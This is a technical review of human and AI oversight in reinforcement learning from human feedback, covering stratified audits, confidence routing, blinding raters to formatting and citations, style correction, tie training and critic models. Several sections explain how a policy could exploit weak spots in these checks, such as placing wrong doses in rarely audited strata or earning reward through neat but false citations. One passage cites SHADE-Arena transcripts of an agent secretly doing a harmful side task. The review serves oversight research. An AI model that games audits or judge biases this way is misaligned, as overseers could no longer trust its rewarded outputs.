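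Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on answers that people had already labelled, so they could compare each estimate with the true result. On three datasets of human preferences, sorting answers into ten strata by score and sampling proportionally from each reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%, depending on the dataset and the judge.

Results were much less reliable when the judge's confidence also determined the number of checks per stratum. In tests on 19 question-answering systems, the task was to estimate how many answers were supported by the evidence they cited. The effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the evidence supported the answers in one stratum, so the rule cut that stratum's checks from 25 to 5. But people found that only 77% of the stratum's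 answers were supported. The paper recommends starting with proportional sampling.

This failure would be more serious in training than in evaluation. Convincing wrong answers are likely to end up in the stratum where the judge's confidence is high, and a rule that relies on that confidence would remove most of the audits there.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, guard against this by adding a constant to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. They measure difficulty by having a smaller model answer each question ten times and seeing how much the answers differ in meaning. Because the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5 and the constant is 0.75, the hardest stratum gets at most about 1.7 times the checking rate of the easiest, apart from rounding. Even with this near-proportional division, the method reduced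 mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling and saved an average of 22.9% of the labels.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

*Confidence routing* divides the work more sharply. People review every output on which the judge's confidence falls below a threshold, and the judge's verdict stands for the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their judge searched the web for evidence and assessed each sentence 50 times. They used the majority verdict as the judge's final verdict, and the share of usable verdicts that agreed with it as the confidence score.

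The judge was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the judge was right only 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers 71.3%. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for those 280 and the judge's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain may be somewhat too high.

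The percentages also imply that the judge gave about 236 wrong verdicts, including some rejections of accurate sentences. About 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences, three times as many as expected in a random sample of that size. The judge was confident in the other 125, so they were not routed to a person. They made up about 60% of the mistakes that remained after routing.

Sending some of the confident verdicts to the same crowdworkers would have made the results worse, because the crowdworkers' majority was wrong on about 290 of those 1,638 sentences, more than twice as many as the judge. Finding a judge's confident mistakes therefore requires better reviewers, such as experts with more time, and a different way of choosing what they review.

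A follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller gain. It compared people with GPT-5-mini, an older and fairly small model, on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception, using thresholds chosen on separate data. On 952 test items, routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. On fact questions that required a web search, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, as in the earlier experiment, but that was three questions out of 180.

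The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the items, which left little room for improvement. These items were also hard to identify from the model's confidence. On three sets of transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone, the model's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance. One set, SHADE-Arena, tests whether a reader can tell that an AI agent is secretly carrying out a harmful task alongside its assigned one. The model misjudged 40% of these transcripts while remaining highly confident. The human raters, who were not specialists, did even worse on the test items from this set.

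Neither study trained a policy on the combined verdicts. If a developer did, errors that the judge confidently accepted would earn full reward, just like accepted errors that a deep audit can't detect.

### When the strata become a detection pattern

A developer has to sort outputs into strata before anyone has checked them, usually by their visible features. If auditors check some strata more often than others, those features then predict whether an error will be caught. Stratifying can therefore make detection depend on how an answer looks, which it was meant to prevent.

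Suppose software classifies answers by their wording. Auditors examine 20% of the answers it labels specialist advice and 2% of those it labels chat, with a penalty of 9 in both strata. If the first check accepts a wrong dose, the average reward is −1 when the answer is labeled specialist advice and 0.8 when it is labeled chat. At first, only 1% of the wrong doses appear in friendly, informal answers, which the software labels chat. If the first check accepts every wrong dose, the exponential update with a step size of 0.5 raises that share to almost half after five rounds and 99% after ten.

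A **minimum audit rate** in every stratum limits how much a policy can gain from such a change. If the minimum is at the break-even rate, accepted errors earn nothing on average in the stratum with the fewest audits, and extra checks in other strata push the average reward for errors there below zero. Wojciak (2023) proves that an existing procedure finds the best way to divide the checks once each stratum has a minimum sample size. A minimum below the break-even rate still leaves some reward for errors, and in the example a 2% minimum leaves most of it.

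A developer who can't audit every stratum at the break-even rate could set each stratum's penalty according to its own audit rate, as in inverse-propensity correction. A penalty of 4 for specialist advice and 49 for chat would make the average reward for an accepted error zero in both. This works only if the audits are equally good. A generalist who spends ten minutes on a chat answer may miss a wrong dose that a pharmacist would find. If the generalist catches a quarter of these errors, a wrong dose labelled chat still gets an average reward of 0.75. Auditors should therefore pass any medical claim to a specialist, whatever the answer's label.

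Shifting the boundaries between strata prevents any one feature from offering lasting protection. If auditors check 20% of answers with tables and 2% of those without, then swap the rates every few updates, they check each kind at an average rate of 11%. A uniform rate of 11% would give the same average with less noise. Shifting is more useful when auditors respond to errors, for example by moving audits to chat once wrong doses start turning up there. But they must already be checking enough chat to notice those errors, and the policy may change again before they adjust the audits.

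The most promising reply is to define the strata by facts that the policy does not control. In a typical training run the policy writes the answer but not the prompt, so a developer can assign each prompt to a stratum before the policy sees it. A question about apixaban then stays in the specialist-advice stratum however casually the policy answers it. The difficulty measure that Liu, Liu and colleagues use would also qualify, because it comes from a different model's answers to the same question. A judge's confidence would not qualify, because it depends partly on how convincing the policy's answer is. The number of passes in a group, which Li and colleagues used to target audits, would not qualify either.

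Even then, the prompt's topic predicts the audit rate. The policy can't move a medical question into the chat stratum, but errors can become more common on chat prompts if audits there are too rare. In long conversations, the policy's earlier replies also influence what the user asks next. Fixed strata therefore work best with a high enough minimum audit rate. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in reinforcement learning with domain-based strata.

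### Evidence from training

Most recent work on stratified human evaluation measures how accurately a sample estimates the quality of a fixed set of answers. The closest study that also trains a model on the results is Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a project at Microsoft. It divides pairs of answers by how doubtful their labels are:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in each pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its choices.
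2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice.
3. People label some of the pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where GPT-4o is most likely to be wrong.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, rank the pairs again and repeat.

The boundaries between trusted and doubtful pairs therefore move in every round. This improved the reward model's accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting all human labels at once. People also checked a sample of the pairs on which the reward model and GPT-4o agreed most, but the sample was less than 0.1% of the data.

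The researchers then trained language models on the resulting labels, using a method that learns directly from recorded choices. Another model judged how often the trained models' answers beat those of the starting model.

| Labels used in training | Chat conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
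| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Random and targeted labelling used the same number of human labels, 6% to 7% of the total, but they differed in more than the choice of pairs. With targeting, the researchers also repeated the human labels to give them more weight, dropped doubtful AI labels and had the final reward model relabel the whole dataset. With random selection, they only added the human labels to GPT-4o's.

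A further test suggests that these other steps were essential. On the chat data, five rounds of targeted labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% when the researchers gave the human labels extra weight and dropped doubtful AI labels. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

The experiment also gives little evidence about whether a policy would adapt to the strata. The pairs of answers came from existing datasets, so the ranking never sorted answers written by the model in training. The final comparison measured which answers a judge preferred, not which errors people missed.

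## Hiding formatting and citations from raters

Blinding changes the first check by altering what the rater sees, whereas audits and spot-checks leave that check as it is. If raters overlook a wrong apixaban dose more often in a tidy table than in plain prose, software can turn the table into prose before they read it.

Researchers use three methods to keep a cue from influencing the results of a comparison, but only removal and rewriting hide it from the rater:

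- **Removing the cue.** Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, entered a model that searches the web in a general chat comparison. They switched off its inline citations there so that the citations wouldn't sway the votes.
- **Rewriting both answers into one style.** Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ask researchers to compare AI answers to scientific questions. They instruct every model to write plain text, and a further language model then removes any remaining differences in format.
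- **Correcting for the cue afterwards.** Raters see the answers as the models wrote them, and an analyst estimates how much style affected the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced such a correction for Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models. It covered length and markdown (a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists), and the ranking of models changed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

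### Correcting a ranking

These leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that turns a gap between two reward scores into a prediction of the rater's choice. Each language model gets a single strength s, and the correction adds a term for style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, such as a difference in length, and γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. The analyst estimates the strengths and γ together from all the votes. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) started with four style features: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

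Suppose a model with polished answers beats a plainer one in 60% of votes. Without the style term, the gap between their strengths is 0.41. If γ is 0.3 and the polished answers score one unit higher for formatting, style accounts for 0.30 of that gap. With the remaining gap of 0.11, the polished model would win about 53% of votes if the formatting were equal.

The method needs each model's style to vary from one answer to the next. If one model always used tables and the other never did, a regression couldn't separate a preference for tables from a preference for the first model's content. Even with enough variation, the estimate may be wrong if style is correlated with something the analyst didn't measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which extends the correction to emotional tone, acknowledges that a positive tone may be more common in better answers.

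A corrected ranking doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on them still learns that people prefer tables. The developer could change the training signal by adding a style term to the reward model and leaving it out when scoring answers. But this subtracts the same amount from right and wrong answers with the same formatting, so it doesn't correct for how the formatting affects raters' ability to tell them apart.

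Suppose raters catch a wrong dose 60% of the time in prose and 20% of the time in a table. Suppose also that half of the summaries in each layout are wrong, and that raters accept every correct one. Tables then score 0.2 higher than prose on average, so the correction subtracts 0.2 from every table's score.

| Summary | Average reward, no correction | With style correction | With tables turned into prose for raters |
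|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, prose | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right dose, table | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wrong dose, prose | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong dose, table | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

After the correction, a wrong dose still scores higher in a table than in prose, while a right dose scores lower. A correction could treat right and wrong answers differently, but the developer would have to know which were which, and blinding doesn't require that. Blinding gives the figures in the last column if raters notice errors in a converted table as reliably as in ordinary prose, which is plausible but needs testing.

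### How strongly cues sway people

On Search Arena, people ask two anonymous models with web search a question and vote for the answer they prefer. Miroyan and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in 2025. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model split the answers into claims and decide whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. SciArena collected over 20,000 votes, and its first group of voters was 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training.

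The table gives the estimates of γ from the two studies. A positive number means answers with more of the feature tended to win.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (together with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |

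If two answers are otherwise equal, a value of 0.29 or 0.27 means that the one with an extra unit on the study's scale gets about 57% of the votes. Search Arena's users therefore rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. SciArena's users favored answers whose citations supported their claims. There, an extra unit of supporting citations corresponds to 54% of votes and an extra unit of bad ones to 46%.

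In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons that had a clear winner. They separated the number of citations from their diversity. An answer that cites four papers once each is more diverse than one that cites a single paper four times. A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

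They found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, whose 31 annotators had doctorates or were working towards them. Diversity added 11.7 points there, and a higher count took away 6.5. People also penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, by 10.1 points. A rater can spot a citation number with no matching entry without opening any sources, so this penalty shows that people look at citations but doesn't show whether they check them against the sources.

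Several differences could explain why the studies disagree:

- **Population.** SciArena's researchers read papers for a living and had training in the task. Anyone could vote on Search Arena.
- **Task.** Search Arena's questions included shopping advice and creative writing as well as facts. Someone who asks for a recommendation has less reason to follow up a reference than someone who wants to know the state of a scientific field.
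- **Presentation.** SciArena gives both models the same retrieved papers and removes most formatting, so a voter has fewer other differences to go by.
- **Measure.** SciArena's own analysis found a slightly positive effect for the number of citations, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one on the same platform. Their analysis held diversity, length and content constant and allowed for differences between models and subjects, so the two numbers answer different questions.

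These results are all correlations, so an answer with many irrelevant citations may have been better in some way that the regression missed. The studies also measured which answer people preferred, but a detection pattern depends on which errors they caught. A rater can prefer the answer with more citations and still notice a wrong dose in it.

Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, came closer to the question by having crowdworkers, experts and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This ranks the kinds of flaw by how much they lower an answer's rating, but it doesn't measure whether an error becomes harder to see when the layout changes. Hosking and colleagues' comparison of assertive and hesitant answers remains better evidence on that point.

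### People and AI judges

Formatting seems to influence AI judges more than it influences people. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference.

| Judge | Bias towards markdown |
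|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 |

Two people then judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. On those pairs, four of the judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human test produced only 60 verdicts, so the true rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 69%. One of the two annotators was Soumik, and the two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what coin flips would give. A third volunteer picked the first response all 30 times, and Soumik left those answers out. The judge models are also old, since the tests date from spring 2025.

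Asking a judge to reason step by step lowered the bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, so most of it remained. Stripping the markdown before the judge reads an answer would remove this cue, and Soumik recommends either doing that or telling the judge to ignore formatting.

Citations affect judges too, though less consistently. Hou and colleagues tested four open-weight judges on the SciArena pairs. An increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with these judges, compared with 1.8 points with people. On ResearchQA, people penalized mismatched citations, but none of the four judges did so significantly.

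Hou and colleagues then deliberately damaged the reference lists without changing the text of the answers. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered a judge's preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. The judges couldn't open the links, so they had to assess references by their appearance. Training a policy against such a judge would reward neat references but provide little incentive for correct links.

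Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that such failures are predictable. They added seven kinds of surface cue to answers, including invented academic citations, and recorded the judges' internal activity. A simple classifier could use that activity to predict when a cue would lower a judge's score. On three benchmarks it hadn't seen, it ranked a case where the score fell above one where it didn't 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a classifier that used only the text. The facts in the answers stayed the same, so these score changes still aren't missed errors.

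Together, the human and AI results suggest that hiding layout is more urgent for AI judges than for human raters. It also has less of a downside with AI judges, because they don't get tired from reading plain text.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have hidden formatting or citations from human raters, trained a model on their judgments and counted the model's errors. Most studies described as blinded hide something else. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, three annotators compared answers from a model before and after training without knowing which was which. This guards against favoritism towards the trained model, but the annotators still saw the formatting, and their votes were used only to evaluate the trained model.

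Search Arena doesn't isolate the effect of citations on votes either. In its general chat comparison, with citations switched off, the model with search got 143 votes, the same model without search got 156, and 245 comparisons were ties. Nobody ran that comparison with citations on. Search Arena itself showed citations, but its users asked different questions and the opposing models were different.

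Half of the missing experiment would be easy. A developer could run the planted-error test with one group of raters seeing the original layout and another seeing plain text, then compare how many errors each group caught in answers that originally had tables and in answers that didn't. This would measure how hiding the layout changes which errors raters catch, without training any models. The expensive half is to train one policy on each group's verdicts and have experts check both policies' answers.

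### Why a blind rater isn't enough

Suppose that blinding works perfectly and raters judge only the content. The trained model can still learn to prefer tables.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified model of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on recorded choices without a separate reward model. They divide the features of an answer into those that determine its quality and *spurious* ones that don't, and assume that raters ignore the spurious ones. They prove that training still gives a spurious feature some weight if preferred answers happen to have more of it, or if it tends to occur together with real quality. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the new data contains the same correlation.

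For small changes from the starting model, the weights w that training settles on satisfy

Σw = (2/β)μ

where μ holds the average difference between the preferred and the rejected answer on each feature, Σ holds the average products of those differences, and β is a constant that limits how far the policy moves. Take two features, accuracy and use of tables, and suppose that preferred answers lead by 0.5 on accuracy and 0.4 on tables. If the average squared difference is 1 for both features and their average product is 0.5, the weights come out at 0.40 for accuracy and 0.20 for tables, in units of 2/β. A third of the total weight goes to tables, although no rater cared about them.

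Even when raters can't see tables, a reward model trained on the original answers will learn to score answers with tables higher if careful answers in the data tend to have them. The developer can prevent this by giving the reward model the stripped versions too, both in training and when it scores new answers.

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and labels each answer the winner half the time. A model that scores answers higher for having tables is then wrong on half of these pairs, and being confidently wrong increases the loss more than being confidently right reduces it. In the example, suppose we add one tie for each ordinary pair, and each tie has a squared difference of 1 in tables and no difference in accuracy. The weights then become 0.46 for accuracy and 0.09 for tables.

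The researchers tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice. In training, irrelevant details such as the street number almost always predicted the better choice too. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, the researchers' own account of the work, reports the model's accuracy when that correlation stayed, disappeared or reversed.

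| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), found that carefully selected ties improved accuracy more than random ones. The researchers first trained a model on ordinary pairs, then picked the ties on which it most strongly preferred one answer. One task used pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer in which the safe one usually had more emojis, and each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had its emojis removed. With 500 ties, accuracy on pairs where this correlation was reversed was 68.4% for selected ties and 59.3% for random ones. On the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

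These experiments used tasks where the researchers controlled the irrelevant features and knew the right choice. Finding ties in real data is harder, and mistakes could be harmful. Suppose raters judge two discharge summaries equally good because they overlooked a wrong dose in one of them. Training on that pair as a tie teaches the model that the difference in dose doesn't matter. In a discussion of their post, the researchers accept that tie training can't go beyond the best available judgment of quality. It is meant for cases where the verdicts are correct but the model learns the wrong lesson from them.

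Ties are safer when both versions come from a single answer. The software that turns a table into prose for the rater also produces such a pair, with the same content in two layouts. If the answer gives a wrong dose, both versions contain the error, so the tie teaches the model only to ignore the layout. No human has to judge the pair, provided that the conversion preserves the content.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) also changes the training signal. Each pair consists of a reference answer, always the preferred one, and the model's own answer to the same question. Often the model's answer is also correct and only the style differs, so ordinary DPO would teach the model to avoid a correct answer. The method uses a judge to identify these pairs, then reverses the preference in them. If a share p of the pairs contains a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets a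 weight of p/(1 − p). With two factual pairs and three that differ only in style, the weight is 2/3, and the net push towards the reference style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0.

The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. If the judge overlooks a factual error, the method reverses that pair too and rewards the wrong answer over the right one.

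### What blinding costs

Layout is sometimes part of an answer's quality. A family doctor can find a dose faster in a medication table than in a paragraph. In Soumik's tests, the judges' preference for markdown was strongest on mathematics, coding and factual questions and weakest on creative writing, which may partly reflect a real advantage in readability. If raters never see the layout, training on their ratings won't reward good layout. A developer could collect a separate rating for presentation and give it a small, fixed weight, so that a good table can't make up for a wrong dose.

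Rewriting carries a greater risk, because the rater judges the rewritten answer while the policy gets the reward for the original. Summary A gives a dose of 5 mg, but the dose in the letter is 2.5 mg. If the rewriting model has access to the letter and corrects the dose, the rater sees a good summary and the policy gets full reward for a bad one. The model might also introduce an error into summary B, causing the rater to reject a correct answer. In the earlier example of a training run with 512,000 answers, a rewriter that changed the meaning of 1% would corrupt about 5,000 verdicts. Those changes might also be systematic, for instance if the rewriter tends to replace unusual doses with common ones.

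A script that only deletes markdown symbols can't accidentally correct an error such as a wrong dose, so it is safer than rewriting when deleting the symbols is enough. Tables need care, because a row of numbers may become ambiguous without its column headings. A list still reads like a list without its bullet points, and most forms of rewriting don't hide an answer's length. SciArena's voters still favored longer answers after the rewriting step, though less than voters on other sites. Making two answers equally long would mean cutting content from one or padding the other, and the rater would no longer be judging what the policy wrote.

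Hiding citations has the most serious drawback, because it takes away the rater's means of checking. With the page reference in summary A, a rater can turn to the right page of the letter and find the correct dose within a minute. Without it, the rater has to search the whole letter, and with only three minutes will probably give up. Raters also can't judge citations they can't see, so a policy could invent them without being penalized. SciArena's users marked answers down for citations that didn't support the text, which they couldn't have done if the site had removed them.

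### One rater for the claims, another for the sources

A developer can avoid this by splitting the evaluation between two raters. One rater sees the claims in plain text, without citations, and judges whether they are correct and complete. The second rater sees one claim at a time next to the passage it cites, and marks whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. The answer gets full reward only if it passes both checks.

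With summary A, the second rater would see "apixaban 5 mg twice a day" beside a line from the letter that gives the dose as 2.5 mg. The contradiction is hard to miss, and the headings and table don't affect the rater's judgment. Having more citations also stops being an advantage, since each one can fail. Hou and colleagues recommend a milder version for ordinary rating, in which a tool shows raters the key passages from the cited sources.

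The language model that sorted citations for Search Arena did roughly the second rater's job. Miroyan and colleagues used its labels to explain votes, not to train a model, and limited it to about 800 conversations because model calls were expensive and many web pages were hard to download. People would cost far more, since answers on Search Arena cited around six sources on average, and at two minutes per source the second rater would need about 12 minutes per answer. In most training runs, a model would therefore check the sources and people would re-check a random sample.

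The split also creates gaps between the two jobs. A claim without a citation never reaches the second rater, so the developer has to reject it or send it for a deeper check. Otherwise the policy can avoid scrutiny by citing less. The second rater sees one claim at a time and can't notice that a drug is missing from the summary, so the first rater has to check for omissions and needs the whole letter to do it. A source can also be wrong. If the letter is out of date, the second rater correctly marks the old dose as supported, and only a first rater with other evidence could catch the error.

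## Critic models that help human raters

Turning a table into prose stops the layout from distracting the rater, but the rater still has to find the wrong dose. A critic model tries to point it out. Given summary A and the discharge letter, a good critic would quote the apixaban row of the table and add that page four of the letter gives 2.5 mg, not 5 mg, which the rater can confirm in a minute.

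A critic takes a prompt and an answer and writes a list of suspected flaws. The simplest critic is an ordinary language model instructed to look for mistakes. Developers can also train a critic with the same loop they use for the policy, starting from people's rankings of several critiques of one answer. But people who can't find the error in an answer can't easily tell which critique has found it.

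### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic for computer code from the GPT-4 family, dealt with this by using errors whose location was known. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT wrote, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once. (OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.)
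3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the program, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether a critique mentions the planted bug, misses other severe problems, invents problems or quibbles, and how good it is overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with it.

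Contractors agreed with one another more often when they knew what the bug was. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests.

Critiques with more comments catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms, so the researchers added a search that lets a developer choose the balance. It makes the critic start a comment by quoting part of the program, generates four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward scores and extends those. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

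reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favors longer critiques, which cover more possible bugs but include more false alarms. Changing λ doesn't require retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training a policy. To find out, they would have had to collect separate ratings and train a policy for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

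Contractors received the critic's comments as a draft of their own review, which they could edit. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, but less often added their own. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per program. Even so, both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked knowledge of particular software libraries.

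Contractors preferred reviews that people wrote with CriticGPT's help to reviews people wrote unaided about 60% of the time when the programs had bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. The assisted reviews were more complete than the unaided ones, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. People mainly helped by removing false alarms.

### The 24% and the 6%

The best-known result concerns ChatGPT's ordinary training data, most of which wasn't code. CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer that a first rater had called flawless. If the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate comparison without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

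These percentages have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would be 6% of the total, the same yield as an unaided second reading but with only a quarter as many readings. If it flagged 60%, they would be about 14%.

Flagged answers were also probably worse than average, so second raters without critiques might have found problems in more than 6% of them. A fair comparison would give the same flagged answers to two groups of raters and show the critiques to only one. Some of the problems reported in the 24% may not be real, because a plausible critique can persuade a contractor to accept a problem that isn't there. The experiment suggests that a critic can help choose which accepted answers to recheck, but it doesn't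 show that critiques make raters four times as good at finding errors.

### Invented bugs and neglected ones

In one published example, CriticGPT reviewed a program that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checks whether the file's path starts with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. It also objected that the program opened files only for reading and that an error message might reveal sensitive information. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated these two issues. A rater who couldn't tell the serious comment from the others might reject a decent program for the wrong reasons.

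CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than ChatGPT did, but many more than human reviewers working alone. Reviewers who used CriticGPT fell between those reviewers and CriticGPT itself. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases while removing some human ones, and that if the new biases in the ratings are consistent, they could make the resulting policy worse.

Their own results point to a likely source of such a bias. CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Training a policy on ratings that relied on this critic would encourage those errors.

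Critics also gave no significant help on difficult competition problems, where contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program from a pair and couldn't run the code. The researchers had generated many programs to find suitable pairs, but gave the critic only one attempt at each. These models are now old, and a current critic would presumably do better.

### Evidence without a verdict

A critique usually combines evidence with a judgment about what the evidence means. Jain and colleagues, whose judge searched the web to check sentences, tested which parts of its output help people. They focused on the 280 sentences where the judge was least confident. One group of crowdworkers checked sentences unaided, and nine other groups each saw a different combination of search results, quotes selected as evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence scores. Each group had about 70 people, and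 the screens included a warning that the AI could be wrong.

The table gives the percentage of ratings that were correct for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row and the share of sentences that the AI got right.)

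Only search results with evidence significantly improved overall accuracy. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong, although the experiment was too small to rule out a drop of a few points. The evidence consisted of word-for-word quotes from web pages, so it could be useful even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Adding reasoning and judgments helped raters more when the AI was right, but made them significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. This over-reliance is not visible in the average. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about an early stage of the project, Bridgers (2024) explained that the team looked at the two cases separately because assistance can raise overall accuracy while making people worse on the items that the AI gets wrong.

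Over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and judgments persisted even when the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to the hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy. Showing opposing arguments for "accurate" and "inaccurate" avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was only 64.9%. That display contained about twice as much text as the next longest, and raters may have ignored it.

The results changed in a later round, when the pool of raters had more experience. Raters without assistance were 74.1% accurate on the same sentences. Showing them evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the fullest display, which included confidence scores, lowered it to 70.0%.

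The study's best overall accuracy was 91.3%, reached when people with evidence rated the 280 sentences and the AI's verdict was used for the rest. When the people had no assistance, accuracy was 89.3%. Practice may account for some of the gain, because the experiment with evidence was open to people who had taken part before. In the later round, accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without.

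### Harder questions and court files

In the follow-up across more varied tasks, Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The researchers call this over-reliance, but on average people did no worse than they did unaided. A closer reading of the answers did show people anchoring on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

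They also tried having the model split each question into parts, with people answering the parts where it was unsure. This raised accuracy on questions about long stories by 25 points but didn't help with detecting deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the task was to decide whether the AI giving advice was deceiving the user, but the model would produce questions about the advice itself, so people were never asked about deception. A critic could mislead a rater in the same way by making many accurate comments about the wrong thing.

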